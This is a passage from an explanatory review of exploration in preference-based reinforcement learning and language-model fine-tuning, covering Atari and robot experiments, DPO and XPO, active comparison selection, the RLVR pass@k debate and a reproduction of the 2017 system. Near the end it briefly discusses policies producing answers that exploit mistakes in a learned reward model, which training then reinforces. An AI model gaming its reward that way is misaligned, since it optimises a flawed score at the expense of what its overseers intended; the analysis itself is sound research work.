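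Other recent work also updates the reward model and the policy together. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a policy to write critiques. Before each policy update, it uses examples with human feedback to update the model that scores those critiques. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) improves the reward model at every step using groups of the current policy's answers.

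Asghari and colleagues succeeded with continuous updates, while Ackermann and colleagues found that longer gaps work better, but an update means something different in each system. In Ackermann and colleagues' method, an update adds no new comparisons and discards the value network. In Asghari and colleagues' method, it adds 64 comparisons of the latest policy's answers, changes the reward model only slightly, and has no value network to disrupt. An update interval that works well in one system is therefore a poor guide to the other. The continuous version will be hard to check independently, because Asghari and colleagues state that they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results.

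## How can an agent never be shown a better strategy?

In Breakout, a good player digs a tunnel through the brick wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and clears bricks on its own. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, a run's score depended greatly on whether the policy discovered this trick. A person who knows the trick can't pass it on, because they can only choose between two clips of what the policy has already done. Updating the reward model more often doesn't help, since the new comparisons also come from the policy's behaviour.

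If the policy never digs the tunnel, no clip shows it and raters can't choose it. The reward model would still score such a clip, but the score would be a guess based on other clips. If the score is low, training gives the policy no reason to dig. Even if it is high, the policy has to dig the tunnel by chance before it can receive the reward.

A better strategy can get lost at three points:

- The policy never produces it.
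- The policy produces it, but the software doesn't select those clips for comparison.
- A person compares it, but too rarely for the reward model to learn from it.

An agent can learn a strategy that doesn't appear at the start of training. An untrained Hopper is very unlikely to do a backflip, yet Christiano and colleagues taught it one, presumably because people could keep choosing the clip that came a little closer. The problem is worse when a strategy has no visible halfway stages, or when those stages look no better than ordinary play. The contractors had to judge only what happened within each short clip, so a clip of the ball chipping away at one side of the wall would look like any other clip of Breakout.

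### How likely is a rare clip to reach a person?

Suppose one clip in 10,000 shows the better strategy and the software picks clips at random. Each comparison uses two clips, so the chance that n comparisons include the strategy at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²ⁿ

The chance that someone sees the strategy is about 13% in a robot experiment with 700 comparisons and 67% in an Atari experiment with 5,500. An Atari run of 50 million steps contains 2 million clips of 25 steps, so the policy would have produced the strategy about 200 times, but there would still be a one-in-three chance that nobody saw it.

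The calculation assumes the strategy stays equally common throughout training. In practice, a policy that is learning to do something else will use the strategy less and less often. The table assumes a rate of 1 in 10,000 for the first 500 comparisons and a lower rate for the remaining 5,000.

| Rate after the first 500 comparisons | Chance that the 5,500 comparisons include the strategy |
|---|---|
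| 1 in 10,000 | 67% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% |

In the last row, nearly all the chance comes from the first 500 comparisons. Doubling the total to 11,000 would raise the chance only from 10.4% to 11.4%. Once the policy has nearly stopped producing a behaviour, collecting more comparisons is a very inefficient way to find it.

The 2017 system instead used disagreement among its three reward models to choose pairs of clips from a pool ten times as large. If the strategy appeared at a constant rate of 1 in 10,000 clips, the 110,000 clips in that pool would include it about 11 times. Whether a person saw it would then depend mostly on the reward models. If all three had learned the same error, they would agree about the clip and the software would not choose it.

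### Why one comparison may not be enough

At the constant rate, 5,500 random comparisons include 1.1 clips of the strategy on average, and the chance of five or more is about 0.5%. The reward model might therefore have to learn from a single example.

The reward model might not even train on that example. Each reward model in the 2017 ensemble held back about 37% of the comparisons. If the three models' samples are independent, all three train on a given comparison only 25% of the time, and none of them does 5% of the time. With the same share held back, Ibarz and colleagues' single reward model had more than a one-in-three chance of missing the example.

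A comparison that reaches the training set may still have little effect. If the reward model is already confident that a clip is bad, the correction for careless answers treats a person's preference for that clip as a probable mistake. The 2017 Atari system also trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so it would eventually discard the comparison.

### Why a changing reward needs more exploration

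The policy's randomness has to produce the first examples of a new strategy, just as a language model's sampling produces its new answers. This randomness can fade as the policy improves if the reward is fixed, but a learned reward keeps changing, so the policy has to stay somewhat random.

Christiano and colleagues trained their robot policies with TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can change the policy. This limit normally preserves enough randomness for exploration, but they expected it to be inadequate with a changing reward and therefore adjusted the entropy bonus. Their ablations don't include a run without the bonus, so the size of its effect is unknown.

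A simple case shows what the bonus can do. Suppose the policy chooses between two actions whose learned rewards differ by d, and the entropy bonus has weight w. The policy that maximises reward plus bonus picks the worse-scoring action with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(d / w))

The 2017 Atari system used a bonus weight of 0.01 and rewards with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the two actions differ by 0.05, the policy picks the worse-scoring one about once in 150 choices, so the agent would soon find out if a new reward model scored that action higher. If they differ by 0.15, the policy picks it about once in 3.3 million choices. The bonus therefore keeps the policy trying actions that score almost as well, but does little for an action that the current reward model scores much lower. Small differences in reward can also add up to a large one over many steps.

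### Games that the policy could not learn from preferences alone

Ibarz and colleagues included three games because exploration in them is difficult. They found that their policy made no progress from preferences alone in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and that additional comparisons didn't help in Hero.

Their policy explored by occasionally acting at random. After the first 100,000 of its 50 million steps, it chose randomly among 18 actions 1% of the time. At that rate, the chance of taking a particular action other than the policy's top-ranked one is 1 in 1,800 at each step. The chance of taking a particular sequence of three such actions is 1 in 5.8 billion, even though three steps last only a fifth of a second. Real play varies more than this suggests, because the top-ranked actions change during training and different actions can have the same effect. But occasional random actions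 are still a poor way to discover a long series of correct moves.

A policy that never scores also gives the reward model almost nothing to learn from, since most comparisons end in ties. Ibarz and colleagues had the labeller penalise the end of a game, so the policy could learn from the comparisons to stay alive, but not where to find points.

### What demonstrations add

To solve this, Ibarz and colleagues recorded an expert playing each game. The policy learned to imitate the recordings before anyone compared its behaviour, so the first 500 comparisons showed more skilful play. The recordings also stayed in the policy's training data for the whole run.

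The table compares the expert with two policies that used the recordings. One learned its reward from synthetic comparisons, including some that the software generated from the recordings. The other trained on the true game score. The recording times assume 15 steps per second.

| Game | Length of recordings | Expert's average score | Policy with learned reward | Policy with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
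| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 minutes | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 12 minutes | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 37 minutes | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Q*bert | 84 minutes | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Enduro | 47 minutes | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |

Demonstrations helped greatly in the first four games. In Q*bert, a policy with recordings and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no recordings. A fifth of the recordings, usually a single episode, brought a significant improvement, and half worked about as well as the full set. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given score. At their rate of 750 comparisons an hour, the full 6,800 take about nine hours, so 20 minutes of expert play adds little time if an expert is available.

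The recordings did more than give the policy a good start. When the team gradually removed the part of the training loss that rewards imitation, scores fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Private Eye, preferences made the imitating policy much worse unless the software also generated comparisons from the recordings. The software paired each clip from the initial comparisons with a random clip of the expert and marked the expert's clip as better. This added 1,000 comparisons to a full run without any further human work. The reward model needed labelled examples of good behaviour even when the policy could already produce it.

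Demonstrations can also lower a policy's score. The Enduro expert played poorly, and the policy reached 1,600 points without the demonstrations but only 1,200 with them. The Breakout expert never used the tunnel. Because the automatic comparisons always favoured the expert, they trained the reward model on the expert's limitations as well as the expert's skill, which lowered the policy's score.

The method was also fragile. Ibarz and colleagues accidentally hid the score display slightly differently in the recordings and in the live game. This mismatch cut the policy's score to zero in the games that relied on demonstrations. They tried to make the policy more robust by adding noise and regularisation, but every attempt significantly hurt performance. Someone rebuilding the system could easily make the same mistake and conclude that demonstrations don't work.

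### Can people guide exploration through their comparisons?

Ibarz and colleagues found that their annotators tended to prefer clips in which the character seemed to be heading somewhere useful. These preferences created what the paper calls "reward pits", which trapped the policy in repetitive, fruitless behaviour instead of leading it to new places.

One likely reason is that the reward model gives reward for each step in the right direction, even if the policy never reaches the goal. A character could keep earning reward by walking towards a door, turning back and walking towards it again, although the person giving feedback meant to encourage it to go all the way to the door.

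Human comparisons can help an agent find a better strategy without showing it one, as they did in Enduro. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the algorithm Christiano and colleagues used struggled in this game, as did training on synthetic comparisons, because random driving rarely overtakes another car. Human comparisons worked better, although they only covered things the policy had already done. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which reinforced the policy's nearly successful attempts and made a successful one more likely.

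The evidence from Enduro is also weaker than it appears, partly because the human result comes from one run. Ibarz and colleagues later trained a different algorithm, based on DQN (deep Q-network), on synthetic comparisons and reached about 1,600 points without demonstrations, while they list the earlier algorithm's score with synthetic comparisons as 0. The two systems differ in other ways, but the later result shows that Enduro doesn't require human guidance. A policy can fail to find a strategy because of the reinforcement-learning algorithm, and changing the algorithm may fix this without changing the comparisons.

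### Exploring before the first comparison

Demonstrations require somebody who can perform the task, which is difficult for a robot with an unfamiliar body. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, instead had the policy explore on its own for 10,000 steps before anyone compared its behaviour. During this stage, it earned the reward

r = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour)

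where the neighbours are states that the policy has already visited. A robot position unlike any earlier one therefore earns more than a familiar one. The first comparisons then show a variety of movements instead of random twitching, which people may find hard to judge.

In three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 synthetic comparisons matched the same reinforcement-learning algorithm trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO, and this version didn't match PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100 comparisons. Each curve averages ten runs.

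PEBBLE differs from the 2017 method in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of early exploration. Two other tests come closer, and they suggest that the exploration stage is useful, though not on every task. Removing the stage from PEBBLE made it worse on Quadruped, a four-legged walking robot. Adding the stage to the rebuilt 2017 method improved it on Quadruped and Walker, a two-legged robot, but Lee and colleagues report no such gain on Cheetah.

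PEBBLE taught Hopper a backflip with 50 human comparisons, made by the researchers themselves, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used 900. The policy algorithms and the people giving the answers differed, so the 18 to 1 ratio is only a rough guide.

This exploration ends before the first comparison. It makes the initial clips more varied, but the policy can still settle on a narrow range of behavior too early once it starts training on the learned reward.

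### Paying the policy to explore during training

Another approach adds an exploration bonus to the learned reward. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed RUNE, which trains three reward models and pays the policy to visit states where they disagree. The total reward is

r = mean of the three predictions + β × standard deviation of the three predictions

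This β is the weight of the exploration bonus, not of the KL penalty. It starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training. If the three models predict 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4, the standard deviation is about 0.5 and the initial bonus is about 0.025. The predictions lie between −1 and 1, so the bonus can't exceed 0.06. It can change which action the policy chooses among those with similar predicted rewards, but it can't make the policy choose an action for which the reward models all predict a low reward.

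Liang and colleagues tried three decay rates for β, halving it roughly every 700, 7,000 or 70,000 training steps. They tuned the exploration settings and reported the best results. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of PEBBLE's success rate over five runs on several robot-arm tasks, with and without RUNE.

| Task | Synthetic comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
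| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 80% ± 40 | 100% ± 0 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% ± 8 | 90% ± 14 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% ± 45 | 80% ± 40 |
| Door Close | 1,000 | 100% ± 0 | 100% ± 0 |
| Door Close | 500 | 80% ± 40 | 100% ± 0 |
| Window Close | 500 | 86% ± 28 | 99% ± 2 |

RUNE did better in 12 of the 14 comparisons in the full set and tied in the other two. But many of the differences depend on very few runs. With five runs, a result of 80% ± 40 means that four succeeded every time and one never did. The 20-point gains on Sweep Into and Door Close therefore each result from a single failed run. The consistent direction suggests that the bonus helps on these tasks, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

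*SENIOR* (2025) uses people's preferences to decide where the policy should explore. It estimates how common each state is in the preference data and in the policy's recent experience, then divides the first estimate by the second. It rescales these ratios to between 0 and 1 and adds them to the learned reward with a weight that shrinks over time.

This should help with a strategy that people liked but the policy has almost stopped using. It can't help much with one that nobody has seen, because a state missing from the preference data gets a ratio near zero. RUNE can in principle help with unseen strategies too, but only if its reward models disagree about the unfamiliar states.

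### Choosing which clips to compare

Better clip selection can only help with behaviour that the policy has already produced, and even there the evidence is mixed. Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Ibarz and colleagues found a consistent benefit from choosing clips by disagreement. Lee and colleagues tested disagreement and a second method, which picks the pairs whose outcome the reward model predicts with the least certainty. Both methods beat random choice on Quadruped, but neither did on Walker or Cheetah.

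*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. PEBBLE and similar methods store a long record of past behaviour and draw clips from all of it. In a simple navigation task, the clips that looked most informative often came from places the current policy no longer visited. Comparing those clips could improve the reward model overall but do little to guide the policy's next steps.

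Query-policy alignment (QPA) picks clips to compare at random from the most recent stretches of behaviour, usually the last ten. It also trains the policy more often on recent experience. With synthetic comparisons, QPA beat PEBBLE on all six walking, running and standing tasks. The 2017 system had less of this problem because its policy algorithms learned only from fresh behaviour.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether using some comparisons on older behaviour would help find good strategies. Drawing 20% or 50% of the clips from the full record made performance worse. This result is compatible with the case for exploration, because an old record contains only what earlier policies did. Suppose one old clip in 10,000 shows a better strategy, and half of a budget of 1,000 comparisons goes to old clips. Those 500 comparisons, with two clips each, have only about a 10% chance of including such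 a clip, so half the budget would probably be used without showing the better strategy.

The result is therefore an argument against searching through old behaviour, but it doesn't show that a policy should stop trying new things. QPA may be vulnerable to the original problem, because people judge only what the policy currently does.

### Training several policies at once

*PB^2* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) shows an example of this weakness in a small navigation task. After four comparisons, both QPA and the paper's own method had learned to favour the upper-left region, although the best reward lay elsewhere. After 20 comparisons, QPA was still stuck there, but the paper's method had found a path to the better region.

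PB² trains three policies on the same learned reward. The first only maximises that reward. The other two also earn a bonus for being easy to tell apart, based on a separate network that predicts from a state which policy produced it. The bonus is λ log q, where q is the probability the network gives to the correct policy. It rises from −1.1λ when the network does no better than chance (q = 1/3) to zero when the network is certain of the correct policy. The navigation experiments used a λ of 0.5 and the walking experiments 0.25.

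A policy gets this bonus only while its total learned reward is at least 90% of the first policy's. The rule is meant to stop the search from drifting into useless behaviour, but its effect depends on the learned reward's zero point, which comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine. If the first policy's total is −100, the threshold is −90, so the other policies have to beat the first one before they get any bonus. Someone reimplementing the method would need to check for negative totals.

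Driss and colleagues compared the methods using very few synthetic comparisons. The table gives the average true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Task | Comparisons | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 | −360 |
| 2D navigation | 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 | −205 |
| 2D navigation | 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 | −251 |
| 2D navigation | 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 | −147 |
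| PointMaze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 | 36 |
| PointMaze | 12 | 85 | 64 | 81 | 58 |
| PointMaze | 16 | 132 | 116 | 91 | 66 |
| PointMaze | 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 | 90 |

PB² came first in six of the eight rows. It often beat QPA by a wide margin, but its lead over the best alternative was usually smaller, and many of the standard deviations exceed 40. It also scored lower with eight comparisons than with six on the navigation task, which is probably noise. RUNE did worse than plain PEBBLE in six rows, so the benefit that Liang and colleagues found on robot arms with hundreds or thousands of comparisons didn't carry over to these tasks.

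The reason may be the reward models. Driss and colleagues tested a version of their method without the bonus, in which they trained each policy on its own reward model from an ensemble. It performed much like QPA on the walking tasks. The reward models had become so similar that training on different ones produced little variety. This is a problem for any method that relies on disagreement within a small ensemble, including RUNE and the clip selection in the 2017 system.

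Variety also makes clips easier to judge. In another test, the synthetic labeller answered at random whenever two clips' true rewards were within 10% of each other, as a person might. A single settled policy produces many such pairs. On Walker, PB² then scored about 750, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. With a perfect labeller, PB² and QPA performed about equally on the walking tasks, so the advantage on Walker seems to come mainly from clearer comparisons. The navigation tasks are therefore better evidence that several policies can find strategies that one policy misses. Driss and colleagues didn't test the method with human labellers.

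*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) presents an algorithm that adds randomness to exploration in a way that allows mathematical guarantees on both the total reward lost during learning and the quality of the final policy. A second version collects pairs of behaviours in batches and chooses which pairs people should compare using optimal experimental design, a statistical method for selecting the most informative measurements. In experiments, it was competitive with training on the true reward while using few comparisons.

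The guarantees assume that an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn a good policy once it has a reward. This assumption can fail in hard games. In Montezuma's Revenge, even the policy trained with both the true reward and the expert's recordings scored 4,640, about a seventh of the expert's average.

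## Does the same limit apply to language models?

The same limit applies to language models, although they start from a much better position than an Atari policy. The supervised model can already write passable answers to many prompts, so people have something worth comparing. But the model can only use feedback on answers it generates, as *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) points out. If it almost never writes a particular good answer, feedback can rarely reinforce that answer, as with the tunnel in Breakout.

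### Temperature and samples per prompt

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and sampling picks one at random using those probabilities. This randomness is the model's exploration. The sampling temperature T controls how strong it is, by replacing each probability p with a value proportional to

p^(1/T)

Suppose a good answer needs an unusual token that has a probability of 1%, and one other token has the remaining 99%. At a temperature of 0.7, the unusual token's probability falls to 0.14%. If the answer needs two such tokens, the probability of sampling both falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500,000.

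Raising the temperature to 1.3 increases the unusual token's probability to 2.8%, but it does the same for bad tokens. If each token in a 53-token summary has a 1% chance of being a mistake, 59% of summaries are free of mistakes. At 2.8%, only about 22% are.

Some systems also cut off the least likely tokens. Asghari and colleagues generated the answers for comparison by sampling each token from only the five most likely. An answer that needs any other token at some step can never appear, however many samples they draw.

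As with rare clips, the chance that n samples include a given answer at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the probability of the whole answer.

| Probability of the answer | 2 samples | 8 samples | 32 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 8% | 28% | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 0.0008% | 0.003% | 0.03% |

Drawing more samples helps a lot with uncommon answers but hardly at all with very rare ones. The starting model therefore matters more than the number of samples, because it determines how likely each answer is to be sampled.

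The table is for one prompt. A general habit, such as checking the arithmetic, can appear in answers to any prompt, so a habit that appears in 1 in 10,000 answers would appear about ten times in a run that samples 100,000. The solution to a particular problem can appear only in answers to that problem.

### How the KL penalty limits the search

A strong KL penalty can keep a rare answer rare even when the reward model scores it highly. Suppose the reference model writes an answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores it 1 point above all the others. At β = 0.1, the policy that maximises the objective writes this answer 2% of the time. At β = 0.05, the figure is 99.8%.

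A weak penalty allows even very rare answers, but the policy still has to sample them during training. If it responds to a prompt 800 times and the probability of a particular answer stays at 1 in a million, there is a 0.08% chance that the answer ever appears.

### What must the comparisons contain?

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, worked out what preference data must cover for two kinds of training to succeed. One is the usual recipe, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. The other is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on stored comparisons without a separate reward model or any sampling. Its loss for one comparison is

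−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

where y⁺ is the answer people preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the Bradley-Terry loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward.

They assume that the reference model wrote the answers in the comparisons. The data then covers a policy π with constant C if

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C for every prompt x and answer y

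If C is 100, no answer is more than 100 times as common under the policy as under the model that supplied the data. Global coverage requires the limit C to hold for every policy, and Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage. The condition is very hard to meet, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²⁴⁹ different 53-token answers, and C must be at least that large if any policy is allowed.

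An example shows how DPO fails without global coverage. Suppose the reference model writes answers A and B half the time each and never writes C, and people like A and B equally. A policy that writes A and B 5% of the time each and C the other 90% has the same DPO loss as the reference model, because the loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. The loss therefore doesn't penalize the policy for usually writing C, an answer nobody has judged.

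Reinforcement learning avoids this because it calculates the KL penalty on answers that the policy itself writes. As soon as the policy writes C, the penalty becomes enormous. If the reward model's outputs stay between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence can't exceed 2R/β, which is 40 for R = 1 and β = 0.05. The data then only has to cover policies within that distance, a condition called local coverage. The shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

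C · √(mean squared error of the reward model on the reference model's answers)

so if C is ten times as large, the squared error has to be a hundred times smaller to give the same guarantee.

Local coverage can still be poor. A policy with a KL divergence of only 2 could write an answer 10% of the time that the reference model writes about once in 5 billion. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence that it would score such an answer correctly. The data doesn't always need to contain the exact answer, though. Song and colleagues also give an example in which the model generalises from the answers in the data to a better one outside it.

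Sampling can therefore help without any new human judgements. Song and colleagues tested this by adding a KL penalty, measured on the policy's own unlabelled answers, to DPO. On the Reddit summarising task, averaged over three seeds, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4% with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% with a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The KL divergence fell for both models. The penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which makes training safer but does not help the policy find unusual answers.

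### Why new comparisons may not be enough

Online DPO collects new comparisons of the current policy's answers in every round. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this passive exploration because the answers come straight from the policy and nothing encourages it to try something different.

They prove that passive exploration can fail even when there are only two possible answers. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which online DPO has a fixed chance of staying well short of the best policy for at least

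½ · exp(1 / (8β))

rounds, with one comparison in each. The reference model gives the better answer so little probability that the policy may never write it. The bound is only 6 comparisons at β = 0.05, but it is about 134,000 at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. This is a worst case, so it doesn't predict how often real training fails. The values of β also assume a particular reward scale.

Their algorithm, XPO, makes a small change to online DPO. In each round, people compare an answer from the current policy with one from the reference model. XPO then adds this term to the loss it minimises:

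α · Σ log π(answers sampled from the reference model)

The term lowers the probability of the reference model's typical answers, which makes other answers more likely because probabilities must add up to 1. The ordinary DPO loss counteracts this when comparisons show that the typical answers were better. The setting α controls the strength of the term.

XPO's guarantee depends on coverability, which measures how well the best possible dataset could cover the policies, and not on how well the reference model's answers cover them. If there are only two possible answers, a dataset split evenly between them covers every policy with a constant of 2, even if the reference model writes one of them once in a million times. The guarantee assumes that training can find the policy that minimises the new loss, which gets harder as β shrinks.

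The experiment is much less convincing than the theory. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with another model supplying the preferences.

| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO in rounds | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K | 73.5 | 72.9 | 76.0 |

XPO leads by 2.0 and 2.3 points on the two chat benchmarks, but according to the paper, changing the seed can move these scores by 3 to 4 points. XPO was slightly behind on both benchmarks after the first round.

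### How many comparisons does active exploration save?

Another way to explore is to have the model write many answers and choose carefully which two a person compares. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had Gemini Nano, a small Google model, write 100 answers to each prompt. They tested four ways of getting a pair:

- Passive exploration uses two random answers.
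- Boltzmann exploration favours answers that the reward model scores highly.
- Infomax uses an ensemble of ten reward models and picks the pair whose winner they disagree about most.
- Double Thompson sampling picks two reward models from the ensemble at random and takes each one's favourite answer.

Double Thompson sampling did best over five seeds. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept collecting information about answers already known to be bad.

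The method saves labels but not computation. An answer the model gives 1% of the time has a 63% chance of appearing among 100 candidates but only a 2% chance of appearing among two. Dwaracherla and colleagues also did not train the language model, Gemini Nano. They improved its output by picking the highest-scoring of 100 answers, so every answer they selected was one the model could already generate.

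The tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues reported in 2026 comes from a system that does train the policy. The system samples 16 answers per prompt and picks the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across 100 small reward networks. For one question about a text's sentiment, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", and the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

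They also ran a version with continuous updates that compared two randomly chosen answers from the 16. Choosing informative pairs gave a higher win rate, so the benefit doesn't come only from updating more often. Choosing pairs this way is close to infomax, which did poorly in the long run in the 2024 experiment. One possible reason is that the policy now improves during training, so fewer of the 16 candidates are bad answers not worth learning about.

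Earlier active methods achieved smaller gains, which Asghari and colleagues put at two to five times. Both tenfold results come from overlapping teams at Google DeepMind and use simulated raters whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The reward models use the same formula, which makes learning easier than it would be with real people. Active exploration probably reduces the number of comparisons needed, but a tenfold reduction is unproven with human raters.

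### Does training find answers the starting model couldn't?

The largest dispute about exploration in language models concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this training mostly makes a model better at producing solutions it could already find.

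Their test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose the starting model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% on average and the starting model 5%. With 256 attempts, the starting model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only one.

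Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the starting models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell.

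They also tried changing the settings that control exploration:

- Sampling 32 answers per prompt in training instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but the starting model still overtook the trained one.
- Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Staying close to the starting model therefore did not preserve its range of solutions.
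- Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the starting model's closed only part of the gap.

Training on solutions written by a stronger model did raise the whole pass@k curve. The expert recordings in the Atari experiments helped in a similar way.

Other groups have found similar results. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports the same pattern in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) counts individual questions and reports that more became unanswerable after training than became answerable. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the model's internal representations and concludes that training changes the distribution of outputs but not how the model represents arithmetic errors.

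*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers the best reply. It tracked problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that a fair number became solvable during training. Other problems stopped being solvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. The paper then grouped problems by how many of eight sampled answers were correct and trained on selected groups. Training only on the group with no correct answers raised pass@256 above the starting model's on two difficult benchmarks, while training on groups with more correct answers could lower it.

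This suggests that much of the loss comes from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve, so pass@256 could fall even while the model learns something new. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) also argues that training can shrink or expand what a model can solve, depending on the stage of training. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that new behaviour is most likely on problems at the edge of the starting model's ability.

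### How good is the pass@k test?

A lucky guess counts as a solution in maths, and one becomes more likely as k grows. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing also cannot easily explain their programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

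A more serious weakness is that failing 256 times doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, then nearly half the time, two separate tests of the unchanged model will give different results on whether it can solve the problem. Some of the apparent gains and losses could therefore be noise, and the paper on overtraining would need repeated tests of an untrained model to show how much.

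There is also no natural cutoff between a new ability and an existing one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, given enough attempts. Whether raising the chance of a solution from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, though someone who asks a question once would certainly notice the difference.

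The evidence suggests that RLVR mostly concentrates probability on solutions the starting model already produces, and sometimes makes very rare solutions common. It is less clear whether the model must also lose other solutions, because results from training only on hard problems suggest that this depends on the choice of problems.

### What carries over to learned rewards?

Nearly all the evidence in this dispute comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. The sampling limit applies to any kind of reward, and the tendency to lose variety probably does too, since training raises the probability of answers that score well.

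The measured gains and losses are harder to extend to tasks such as giving advice or summarising, which have no single correct answer and so no obvious equivalent of pass@k. A program that checks solutions also accepts a correct one however unusual it is, while a reward model may give a low score to a good answer unlike any in the comparisons it was trained on. Training can then teach the policy to avoid a better answer that it is already able to write.

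More exploration can also do harm when the reward is learned. If one answer in 1,000 exploits a mistake in the reward model, a run that samples 16 answers to each of 1,000 prompts will produce about 16 such answers, and training will reinforce every one. Temperatures and sample counts that work well with a programmatic check may therefore speed up over-optimisation with a fixed reward model. Sending unusual answers to people for comparison reduces this risk.

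## What happened when people rebuilt the game and robot experiments?

People who rebuilt the 2017 system usually got an agent to learn something from comparisons, but most independent attempts covered only one or two of its games. The most detailed account is Matthew Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). Rahtz rebuilt the system from the published paper as a side project. It took him eight months, though he had considered three a pessimistic estimate.

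He had three goals and reached all of them:

| Task | Who compared the clips | Typical time for one run |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a dot to the centre of a square | Synthetic labeller | 1 hour |
| Pong | Synthetic labeller | 13 hours |
| Staying level with other cars in Enduro | A person | 2.5 hours, including the labelling |

Rahtz designed the moving-dot task as an easy first test. The Enduro task repeats one from the 2017 paper, in which Christiano and colleagues taught the behaviour with about 1,300 comparisons. Changes in the background had disrupted their agent's driving, so Rahtz added a time limit that ended the game before the weather changed.

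Rahtz spent about $850 on computing, on top of free time on his university's cluster. Christiano and colleagues put the computing cost of one Atari run at about $25, so $850 would have paid for 34 runs at that price. Most of Rahtz's effort went into finding mistakes. He spent four times as long getting the code to work on a supposedly simple environment as he had writing the first version.

### Pixels that were normal for only one network

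Both the policy and the reward model take the game's images as input. Rahtz normalised the pixel values for the policy but forgot to do the same for the reward model. His runs failed for a couple of months before he found this and a related mistake in normalising the rewards.

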